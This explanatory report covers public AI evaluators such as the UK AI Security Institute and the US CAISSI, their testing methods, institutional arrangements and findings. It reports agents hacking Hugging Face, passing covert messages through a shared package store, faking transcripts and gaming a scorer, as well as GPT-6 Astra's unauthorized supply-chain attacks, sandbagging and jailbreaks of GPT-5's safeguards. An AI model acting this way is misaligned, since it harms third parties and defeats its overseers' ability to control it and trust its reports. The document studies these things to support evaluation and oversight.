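# Public evaluation of AI models: what a government-funded independent evaluator can add, and what stands in its way

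## What is a public evaluator of AI, and which ones exist?

A public evaluator is a government-funded body that tests AI models it did not build. The two best known are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), set up in November 2023, and a US centre now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super Intelligence" is the current US administration's term for AI in general. CAISSI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's agency for measurement science. Both bodies concentrate on frontier models, the most capable current general-purpose models. They test some of these models before public release, but neither is responsible for approving releases.

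### What an evaluation is

In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology defined evaluations as "thorough assessments of a system's safety-relevant properties". This broad definition covers tests used to answer quite different questions.

A capability test measures what a model can do. A common test in computer security is the capture-the-flag challenge. The evaluator hides a piece of text, the flag, in a target system, gives the model software tools, and sees whether it can break in and find the text. Scoring is easy because the model either returns the flag or doesn't.

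In a test of safeguards, the evaluator tries to get past the protections that a developer has added to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse or filtering its answers. A tester might ask for help with a forbidden task, get a refusal, and then disguise the request in different wording until the model helps. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute introduced a technique for automatically generating universal jailbreaks, which are inputs that defeat a model's safeguards across many different requests.

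The remaining kind tests how a model tends to behave when nobody has asked it to misbehave. The evaluator gives an AI agent (a model that can take actions with software tools) an ordinary-looking job in a simulated setting and watches whether it does anything it wasn't authorized to do. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) in such simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

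These are easy to confuse, which can lead people to misread the results. A high score on capture-the-flag challenges shows that a model could help someone break into a computer system. It doesn't show whether the model's safeguards would prevent that person from getting help, or whether the model would ever attempt a break-in unasked. The tests also need different set-ups, because evaluators want the filters off when they measure the limits of a model's ability but need them on when they test the filters themselves.

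### Five roles that people confuse

Suppose a company announces that its new model gives a novice no useful help in making a chemical weapon. Several kinds of organisation might deal with that claim.

The developer is the company that built the model, and it has usually run its own tests. A private evaluator is a company or non-profit outside government that runs new tests on the model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, name Apollo Research and Faculty AI among the firms that have grown up around AISI and the summit that launched it. An auditor checks the company's claims and procedures against a stated standard, and may never use the model itself. For example, it might check whether the company ran the tests that its own safety policy promises, and whether it ran them on the version it released.

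A standards body writes that standard. One example is the joint AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. A regulator can legally demand documents, order changes or impose fines, whether or not the company agrees.

A public evaluator does much the same work as a private one, but with public money and access to government secrets. In 2023 the UK department said its new institute was "not a regulator", would not label any system safe and would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions". In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee treated this arrangement as a weakness. It pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety.

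The AI Security Institute (AISI) also does not certify AI systems. Its October 2024 publication *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the science as "too nascent" for an independent evaluation to give confident assurance that a system is safe.

In practice one organisation can hold several of these roles, which causes much of the confusion. CAISSI is part of a standards agency, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists helping with voluntary industry standards among the centre's tasks, alongside evaluations. The European Union's AI Office is a regulator that may also evaluate models. A proposal to "strengthen" a public evaluator could therefore refer to any of these roles, so it helps to ask which one is meant.

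### One pre-deployment test from start to finish

A pre-deployment test evaluates a model before its public release. AISI's 2024 account is the fullest description of how one runs, but AISI presented parts of it as an "ideal end state", so the timings below are better read as targets than as what always happens.

A public evaluator's work depends on voluntary agreements with developers. The American body announced its first, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft, and xAI signed theirs in May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the terms cover testing before and after release, joint research, and work in classified environments.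 In *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, Microsoft describes the benefit of its agreements with the American and British bodies as combining government expertise with its own experience of running AI at large scale.

The developer and the evaluator both have secrets to protect. The developer does not want news of an unreleased product to leak, so AISI gives a code name to each main company and each testing exercise, and divides its staff into named groups that see only what they need. The evaluator does not want the developer to log the test questions, because the company could then train its next model on the answers, leaving the test with very little value.

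Before a model arrives, evaluators have done most of the work of choosing which threats to test for. AISI begins with risk modelling, which means tracing a path from something a model can do to a harm in the world, for instance from skill at coding to an attack on a power grid. Evaluators design the test around that path. If the worry is an inexperienced attacker, the questions should sound like a novice's, and AISI suggests taking them directly from recorded sessions with novices. When an ability is too dangerous to test directly, evaluators use a harmless stand-in task, and domain experts have to check that success at it indicates the dangerous skill.

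AISI then writes out the full evaluation plan in advance, including a draft of the report. Scientists in other fields call this preregistration and value it because it stops researchers from fitting their method to the result they want. AISI does it largely because the release may be days away once it has the model, which leaves no time to argue about methods. The document sets out the background, the tasks, the points of comparison, the scoring rules and the kind of headline claims to expect. It leaves out the final prompts and settings, which nobody can tune without the model.

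AISI asks developers for the version of the model that customers will get and a "helpful only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. It also wants to be able to switch safeguards on and off, and to fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on chosen examples. It asks for regular talks with the company's own testers, who know the model's quirks and can share their internal results for comparison. In the United States, NIST reports that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards.

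Time for testing is short, so in 2024 AISI was considering doing most of it on an earlier, similar model as a proxy for the one the company would release. AISI acknowledged that it was an open question how similar the two models had to be.

**The test runs.** AISI planned its testing in tiers, with a worrying result at one tier triggering the next.

| Tier | What evaluators do | Time |
|---|---|---|
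| Light | Automated question sets and tasks across many areas | A few days; 1–2 weeks with checks and reporting |
| Standard | Hand-tuned prompts and tools, new attack strategies, some work by human experts | 1–2 weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert red-teaming, sometimes studies with human volunteers | Several weeks |

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model or its safeguards fail. In one form that AISI uses, an expert works through the fixed steps of a scenario, such as a particular crime. In another, the expert starts with a loose goal, such as AISI's example of "make a lot of money", and sees how far the model can take it. The studies with volunteers measure uplift, meaning whether people with the AI do better at a task than people with only existing tools such as internet search. These studies bear most directly on misuse, but they are also the slowest, so AISI cannot run them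 for every danger. It hopes that quicker tests can stand in for slower ones, but said in 2024 that nobody yet knew how far they could. If a quicker test missed a danger, AISI would never run the slower tests for it.

At every tier, the evaluators also work on elicitation, which means finding the prompts, tools, computing budget and number of attempts that bring out a model's best performance. They tune these on one set of tasks and score the model on another, because using the same tasks for both would inflate the score.

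A cyber exercise that the AI Security Institute (AISI) described in August 2026 gives a sense of the scale of this work. The exercise compared two test environments and was not a pre-deployment test, but it used the same kind of setup. Seven models made 122 runs on two cyber ranges, which are mock computer networks for practising attacks. The agents worked inside virtual machines, walled off from AISI's other systems. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber filters and left internet access on, since a capable human attacker would have it too. The downside of this realism was that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during the exercise.

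Capture-the-flag tasks are easy to grade because the model either captures the flag or doesn't. Open-ended answers are harder. Experts write a rubric that lists what a full or partial answer must contain, a second language model marks the answers against it, and AISI calibrates that marker against scores from human experts. Partial credit shows whether a model that failed a ten-step attack got stuck at the second step or the ninth, which is useful because the next model may go further. Since a raw percentage means little on its own, the evaluators then compare the scores with those of other leading models or of people, expert or not depending on the threat.

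AISI sensibly warns against making strong claims from automated tests alone, so a test that stops at the light tier can support only modest conclusions.

The evaluator tells the company what it found but does not share its full testing method. Ideally, it reports early enough for the company to fix problems before release, such as a safeguard that failed against a particular attack. AISI also briefs policymakers in the UK and allied governments. In the United States, experts from several agencies can take part in evaluations and give feedback through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce. Findings that involve national security are difficult to share because the developer may need to know something that the government would prefer to keep secret. In 2024, AISI was still working out how to handle such findings.

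After that, the decision to release is the company's.

Much of this work stays private. By May 2026 the American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, but NIST's list of publications names only a handful, most of them on Chinese models. One likely reason is that anybody may test and discuss a released model, whereas results on an unreleased one depend on a confidential agreement. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) fits this pattern, because the Chinese company Moonshot AI had already released Kimi K3 when the British and American evaluators published their joint study. Some results of pre-deployment tests have also been published, including joint reports in late 2024 on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Outsiders therefore see only a sample of the evaluations, and the evaluators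 and companies have considerable influence over what it includes.

### Where these bodies came from

The British institute grew out of a government taskforce on foundation models that began operating in April 2023 (OECD, *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)*, 2026). In November 2023, the UK hosted the first major international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and turned the taskforce into a permanent institute.

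People often argue for a public evaluator by saying that companies should not mark their own homework. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology argued more carefully that most evaluations of the most advanced systems were taking place inside the leading AI companies, without a common standard, and that neither governments nor other outsiders could verify the results. That would be true even if the companies were honest. The department added that ministers could hardly make good rules for a technology they did not understand, and it gave the institute the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI.

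The United States announced its own institute, at NIST, in the same week as the summit. The two countries agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly, and an international network of such institutes first met in San Francisco that November. Both countries' institutes were founding members, and both have since changed their names. The UK institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June and was later renamed again.

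### The main bodies in December 2026

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which founded the AI Security Institute (AISI), is being broken up. On 22 July 2026 the government announced in *Machinery of Government changes* that other departments would take over its functions and that responsibility for AISI "will move to the Cabinet Office", the department that supports the prime minister. The government gave no date for the transfer, and AISI's website still names the old department as its home. For now, AISI is best described as belonging to the Cabinet Office.

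Some of the other bodies test frontier models, some mostly write guidance or fund research, and China's is closer to an association than an agency. Where the table lists a year beside a parent body, the entry shows the arrangement at launch.

| Body | Parent body | Main tasks | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office (move announced July 2026) | Tests before and after release; safety research; advice to government | Government decision; voluntary agreements |
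| US: CAISSI | NIST, Department of Commerce | National-security evaluations of US and foreign models; guidelines; help with voluntary standards | Decision of the commerce secretary; voluntary agreements |
| EU: AI Office | European Commission | Supervises providers of general-purpose models; may evaluate models | AI Act (2024) |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency (2024) | Evaluation methods and guidance | Government decision |
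| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University (2024) | Research on testing and safer models | Government designation |
| Canada: AI Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2024) | Research on AI risks, partly through grants | Government programme |
| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (2024) | Evaluation and policy research | AI Basic Act (in force January 2026) |
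| France: INESIA | Secretariat-General for Defence and National Security, with the economy ministry (2025) | Coordinates evaluation work at existing state bodies | Government decision; no separate legal entity |
| Australia: AI Safety Institute | Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025) | Testing and advice; shares research with AISI | Government decision |
| China: AI Safety and Development Association | No single parent; a network of research institutions (2025) | Research exchange and contact with foreign institutes | No statute of its own |

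## Why not leave testing to AI companies and private evaluators?

AI companies already test their own models, and private evaluators test some of them again, so taxpayers might reasonably ask what they get for funding more testing. Supporters of public evaluators have five main answers, which concern conflicts of interest, private evaluators' dependence on AI companies, underfunded research, comparisons between rivals, and state secrets. Some of these answers justify only having an outside tester of some kind, or giving public money to private ones, and aren't enough to justify a tester inside government.

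### The developer's conflict of interest

A company that finds a danger in its own model may have to delay a release, pay for new safeguards or explain itself to a regulator. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues argue in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that this creates a conflict of interest when the company designs, runs or interprets a test.

A company can skew the results of its own tests without lying. For example, a company testing whether its model could help a novice grow a dangerous virus can choose harder or easier questions, give the model two attempts or two hundred, and stop once the results look reassuring. It could defend each of those choices individually. A dishonest company could also prompt or train the model to hide particular abilities during a test, which researchers call sandbagging.

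On the other hand, companies know their models better than anyone else, and they sometimes publish bad news. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI later acknowledged in a technical report that its safeguards had failed, and said it had hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its main findings. But someone who read only that report could not tell what OpenAI had left out.

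Thurnherr and colleagues think that how serious the company's conflict of interest is depends partly on the size of the danger and partly on whether outsiders can verify the company's results. Where verification is easy, it makes sense to let the company do much of the testing. The conflict of interest is therefore a strong argument for outside checks, but a private firm could do them.

### Who pays the private evaluator?

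A private evaluator needs income and access to models, and AI companies can supply or withhold both. If it depends on repeat business from the companies it tests, it has a reason to keep them happy.

Credit-rating agencies show the risk of having evaluators paid by those they evaluate. An agency such as Moody's judges how likely a bond's issuer is to repay it, and the issuer usually pays for the rating. Before the financial crisis of 2008, the agencies gave their top grade to many securities backed by American home loans, and many of these later collapsed in value. An issuer that disliked one agency's rating could go to another, so a strict agency risked losing fees.

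AI evaluators differ from credit rating agencies in a few ways. Bond issuers needed ratings because many large investors would not or could not buy unrated bonds, which gave the agencies some leverage over their clients. An AI company can usually release a model without any outside evaluation, so its evaluator has even less leverage. Investors can also eventually check ratings by counting how many top-rated bonds default. If an evaluator reports that a model gives no useful help with a weapon, years may pass without anyone learning whether that was true. But AI evaluators can look better than rating agencies in one respect, because some refuse fees from the companies whose models they test.

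### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has a policy of taking no payment from companies for independent assessments. Its investigation of the Hugging Face attack illustrates what a private evaluator can achieve and what it still depends on even when it charges no fee.

The attack began with a test in which OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of tasks in which an agent must break into a program using one specified weakness. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but some of those with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave each other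 messages in a shared store of software packages.

About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the correct answers to their tasks. But they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would also read the record of their work and fail any agent that had cheated. Much of what they did next was an attempt to get around this imaginary check. METR concluded that the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face did so mainly to find out how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. In at least 96 transcripts, agents had also faked part of the record, appearing to run one command while running another. The fakes that METR found were small experiments and easy to spot.

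Benchmark scores would not have revealed any of this, so the investigators needed about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and long conversations with nine OpenAI researchers. They also needed OpenAI to keep agreeing to give them access. OpenAI initially planned to give them two days on its premises and about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which they already had. METR then traced a random sample of 100 messages back to their senders and estimated that the agents in its data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

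Despite this cooperation, the terms of the investigation were narrow. METR and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added, and OpenAI set the dates. The investigators could not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and its own inquiry. They also could not query the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents involved, which OpenAI had also blocked its own researchers from using. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a high-level description of the investigation's terms. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes it.

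The three investigators had only six days on site and more than a thousand very long transcripts to read, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and could not rule out that it had misled the investigators.

Dependence on access can influence an evaluator's report even when nobody is paying for it. METR took no fee, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It stands by its conclusions, but writes in a footnote that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, that it was "consciously aware" its report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected its judgment calls during drafting and redaction.

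On the forum LessWrong, one commenter under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected that the report shouldn't be called independent because OpenAI could redact it and refuse to cooperate next time. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets when it investigates accidents. Another reader pointed out that OpenAI had let the team come back for more data. The first commenter is right about the terms of the investigation, but the findings are harder to dismiss because they were unflattering to OpenAI. The agreed questions probably limited the report more than the redactions did.

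A public evaluator would not automatically do better. Public money would replace the free credits from AI companies, but AISI and CAISI also work through voluntary agreements, so a company can refuse them access too. Concern about evaluators' dependence on companies favours a public body most clearly when the law gives that body a right of access.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

An outside evaluator depends on the company's staff as well as its management, because the staff know which data exist and what the data mean. In October 2026 a dispute over contact between evaluators and staff became public.

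OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and that Korbak was METR's technical point of contact. Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job, and said OpenAI had told him verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR.

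Wang gave a different account, saying that OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and that its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter published on 8 October, the three denied leaking to the press concerns about the monitoring of a new OpenAI model. They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

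OpenAI disputes this account. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, quotes the company's statement that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini's publication, *Fortune*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not connect the dismissals with METR or Hugging Face. It has not specified what each person did.

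An outsider can't tell from these statements who is right. A company can have good reasons to punish the mishandling of secrets, and only Korbak says that OpenAI gave contact with METR as the reason. But OpenAI's remaining staff don't know all the facts either, and those who are unsure which conversations with an evaluator are safe may say less, even if OpenAI acted properly in all three cases.

### Tests that nobody wants to pay for

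Funding is a separate problem from conflicts of interest. Economists call something a public good when one person's use of it leaves no less for others and it is hard to exclude anyone from using it. A published method for detecting a dangerous ability nearly fits this definition.

Suppose that developing such a method would cost $2 million and be worth $1 million to each of five AI companies. Together they would gain $5 million, but no company would pay for it alone, and each would prefer to wait for a rival to do so. The people who would suffer most from a biological attack are not customers in this market, so no company counts the test's value to them when it sets its budget. We should therefore expect companies to spend too little on such methods, and more on tests that help sell their products.

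This is a good argument for public money, but not necessarily for testing by civil servants, because a government can give grants to universities and private evaluators. Thurnherr and colleagues expect grants to produce more evaluators, more replication and more experimental methods, but weaker quality control. Public money can also fund published tools such as AISI's Inspect, which outside evaluators can use to build and run their own tests.

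The benefit also depends on whether other people can use the work. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research. An unpublished finding may still help the government and the company concerned, but it does little for anyone else.

### Comparing rival companies, and the example of crash tests

If each company tests its own model with its own questions and settings, the results can't show which model is more dangerous. A shared evaluator could test every model the same way. AISI's 2026 cyber exercise allowed this kind of comparison because the models faced the same mock networks. Companies may also be more willing to give unreleased models to a government body than to a firm that depends on fees from their competitors.

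The familiar model for public evaluation is the car crash test. ABC News describes how the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside into walls. Government researchers analyse the results, share them with the public and set national standards. Buyers can then compare cars from different manufacturers without trusting the manufacturers themselves.

AI evaluators are some way from being able to do this. The highway agency can buy a car from a dealer and wreck it without the manufacturer's permission, but evaluators can't test a model before deployment unless the developer gives them access. Crash testers use a dummy in place of a human body, and the physics of hitting a wall doesn't change much from year to year. AI evaluators have no equally settled stand-in for a terrorist or a criminal gang, and developers can update a model after the test. A model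 may also detect that it is being tested, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did when they ran more cleanly during emissions tests. The highway agency can also turn its findings into binding rules, which neither AISI nor CAISI can do.

Comparing AI models does not require a government tester. Anyone with a paid account can compare models after release, and private firms can follow a common standard. A single official test might do harm if it measured the wrong thing, because every company would then work toward the same wrong goal. A public evaluator has the greatest advantage before release, if rival companies all trust it enough to give it access to their models.

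### Secret knowledge of threats

A test of whether an AI model can help with weapons should reflect what real attackers lack. Governments may know this from intelligence work or from their own weapons specialists, and they cannot freely share it with a start-up.

Some private staff hold security clearances, but Thurnherr and colleagues consider large-scale work with classified material difficult in the private sector, and impossible for the most sensitive material in some areas of national security. This is the only argument that clearly calls for testers inside government, or contractors working closely with them.

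Much of the testing for biological risk, however, concerns ordinary laboratory skills, such as working out why an experiment failed. A specialist can write good questions about these skills without seeing classified information. Thurnherr and colleagues warn against overestimating how much of the work needs a security clearance.

### The case for private evaluators

Some people accept all these problems and still prefer private evaluators, for reasons that go well beyond saving public money.

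Private bodies can move quickly. Government agencies tend to be cautious with taxpayers' money and slow to build teams in new fields, whereas a start-up can try a method that may not work and hire people with the rare skills it requires. METR's investigators were at OpenAI on the evening of 29 July, the day the two sides reached an agreement, and they published on 26 August. The final report was 91 pages long, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

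Private evaluators can also specialise. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), published before the Hugging Face attack, found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish them, or to appear to have done so. An agency that must cover chemical weapons, cyber attacks and several other subjects may struggle to follow one problem so closely.

Several evaluators using different methods can catch one another's mistakes, but if the only tester is a public one, its errors may go unnoticed. Thurnherr and colleagues worry that a public institute could become a "single point of failure", especially if its budget shrinks. Private evaluators are also more independent of ministers. ABC News reported that CAISSI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which led critics to fear political interference.

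The argument from competition depends on who pays for the testing, though. If developers choose and pay their evaluators, evaluators may compete by giving favorable results, as credit rating agencies did. In the United States, insurers fund their own crash tests through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. They have reason to want demanding tests because they pay out when people are injured. Private testing works well there because insurers want to find out about a car's flaws, whereas AI developers often don't want evaluators to find flaws in their models. An evaluator that avoids political pressure by keeping its distance from government may also still be very close to the companies it tests.

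Other industries have mostly ended up with a mix of public and private auditing. A study of nine auditing regimes, cited by Thurnherr and colleagues, found that public bodies, or private auditors they appoint, tend to play a larger role where risks are high and information is sensitive. Too much public involvement could make a regime less efficient, according to the same study.

### The White House accord and its missing auditors

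The United States is now trying an arrangement that leaves most of this work to the companies and the outside evaluators they hire. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised to monitor risks, set up internal controls, hire outside auditors or evaluators to assess those controls, and have an independent board committee oversee the findings.

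The accord is voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms for the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. ABC News reported that, as of early November, the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

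The accord itself had no deadlines, but in December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have convened an independent board committee to review compliance. The companies and the task force set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

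There is also no agreed definition of a qualified auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord leaves open who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires, and how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. A company might hire a firm that helped design the controls being assessed, or agree to a scope so narrow that it leaves out the main dangers.

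Desai heads Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, and she recommends minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts, independent quality review and, where appropriate, accreditation. Such rules could bring business to firms like hers. Depending on their wording, they could also exclude a group such as METR, whose strength is technical investigation rather than auditing company procedures. Her remedy warrants more caution than her diagnosis, because the December commitments, as Stan lists them, still do not define a qualified auditor.

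The word "auditor" leaves another gap, because an auditor does not have to test the model. As listed, the December commitments would let a company meet every deadline without any outsider running a new evaluation.

### Deciding who should design which test

Whether testing should be public or private is probably too broad a question, because the answer can differ from one test to the next. Thurnherr and colleagues propose criteria for deciding who should design a particular evaluation. The group has experience in both sectors, as one co-author worked at the UK institute and another at Apollo Research, a private evaluator.

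Their procedure has two steps. The first is to identify who has the expertise, information, money and access to models needed to design the test. The second is to ask which of those candidates would be quick and efficient, and which would be independent enough for the danger in question. If a capable candidate has a conflict of interest, the government should ask whether, and how quickly, it could detect a bad test.

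The table applies these criteria to two tests. The first, which Thurnherr and colleagues discuss, measures whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon. The second is an ordinary reasoning benchmark, a fixed set of problems with known answers in subjects such as mathematics and logic. Thurnherr and colleagues do not discuss the second test, so this report extends their method to make the judgments in that column.

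| Criterion | Biological-weapons test | General reasoning benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Rare; government weapons specialists have some of it | Common in universities and companies |
| Sensitive information | May need classified material | None, apart from keeping the answers hidden |
| Urgency | High if no adequate test exists | Low, since many benchmarks exist |
| Harm from a bad test | Could fall on the whole public | Mostly falls on customers who pick the wrong model |
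| Access to the model | Extensive, including ways around its safeguards | Ordinary customer access |
| Cost | High | Usually much lower |
| Ease of checking | Low for outsiders without clearance or access | High, since others can rerun the questions |
| Best placed to design it | Public evaluator, in-house | Universities, private evaluators or companies |

The developer has a conflict of interest in both cases, because it wants a low score on the weapons test and a high one on the reasoning benchmark. An outsider has to worry that the company did not try hard enough to bring out the model's abilities on the weapons test, and that it trained the model on the answers to the reasoning benchmark. A private evaluator can guard against training on the answers fairly cheaply by keeping some questions secret, so a government has little need to design reasoning benchmarks itself.

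These criteria concern who designs a test, though someone else may run it. The two jobs can be hard to separate because experts often have to work with a particular model to find the best way to draw out its abilities.

A small change to the weapons test also changes who should do the testing. Suppose the evaluator plans an uplift study on volunteers to measure whether a model could help an amateur use information that is already public. The possible harm is still very large, but designing the study probably requires neither classified material nor special access to the model. For this test, Thurnherr and colleagues would have public bodies fund several outside groups, and perhaps also require AI companies to develop tests that others can verify.

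## What have public evaluators found?

A public evaluator may discover a danger that the developer missed, or confirm one that the developer already knew about. Confirmation is useful, but it is weaker evidence that the public needs its own evaluator. For each finding, we should ask whether the developer already knew about the danger, whether anybody acted on the finding, and whether an outsider could check it. None of the cases below does well on all three.

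### Holes in GPT-5's safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with several layers of protection against its use for biological weapons. The company had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, and a separate monitor checked its answers for anything that slipped through. Before the release, OpenAI let AISI study things an ordinary attacker would not have had: prototypes of these safeguards, the monitor's design, the policy behind it and its written reasoning.

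AISI found several jailbreaks that got past GPT-5's refusals without making the model less capable, according to the system card, the safety document OpenAI published with the model. The monitor flagged most of the resulting outputs, but one jailbreak got past every layer of safeguards, and OpenAI said it was patching that one. It added that anyone developing the same attack in real life would have set off many warnings and eventually lost their account. That is less reassuring if the attacker keeps opening new accounts.

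In September 2025 OpenAI gave a fuller account of the work, which also covered ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer for its user. AISI had sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports. Some led to engineering fixes, and others to changes in how OpenAI trained its filters or enforced its policies. The same month, AISI published its own post on these "voluntary collaborations" with OpenAI and Anthropic.

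The most specific fix came from the American centre's work on ChatGPT Agent. Its testers found two previously unknown security flaws and combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent. This would have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

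In these cases the evaluators found something new and the developer acted on it. But the evidence for the fixes comes from OpenAI, and outsiders can't repeat the attacks, because publishing a working jailbreak for biological weapons would be reckless.

### A snapshot of 2025

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of research on more than 30 models. AISI had found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested, so GPT-5 was not unusual in having them. Some safeguards were improving quickly, though. For certain kinds of malicious request, AISI found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart.

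In one of the report's most useful results on biology, non-experts who used a frontier model to write a laboratory plan for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable plan as those who had only the internet. The effect was large even at the low end of the confidence interval, which ran from 2.8 to 7.9. A workable plan is still some way from success in a laboratory, where a beginner's lack of practical skill may be the bigger obstacle.

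To measure models' skill at cyber attacks, AISI estimated how long each test task would take a human expert, then calculated the task length at which models succeed half the time. This length grew from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling about every eight months.

The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI had cut that estimate of the doubling time from eight months to 4.7 months by February 2026. This raises the yearly growth in task length from about 2.8-fold to about 5.9-fold. Two models then beat the faster trend, and it was unclear whether they had started a new trend or made a single jump.

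The trends report is therefore best read as a record of 2025. A single developer would have struggled to compile it, since each company knows its rivals' models mainly as a customer would. But AISI pooled its results, said it did not mean to compare developers, and withheld details of its riskiest tasks. Readers can't tell from the pooled figures which company's model had a weakness or whether the company fixed it.

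### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was one of the models that broke the trend. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published later that month, reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model could complete a task at that level before April 2025.

Capture-the-flag tasks test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack may require dozens of steps. AISI therefore also used The Last Ones, a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI stopped each attempt at 100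 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Mythos Preview was still improving at that point, so a higher limit would probably have raised its score.

AISI said that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network. AISI could not be sure about well-defended systems, because the mock network had no active defenders and lacked security tools that real networks often have, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

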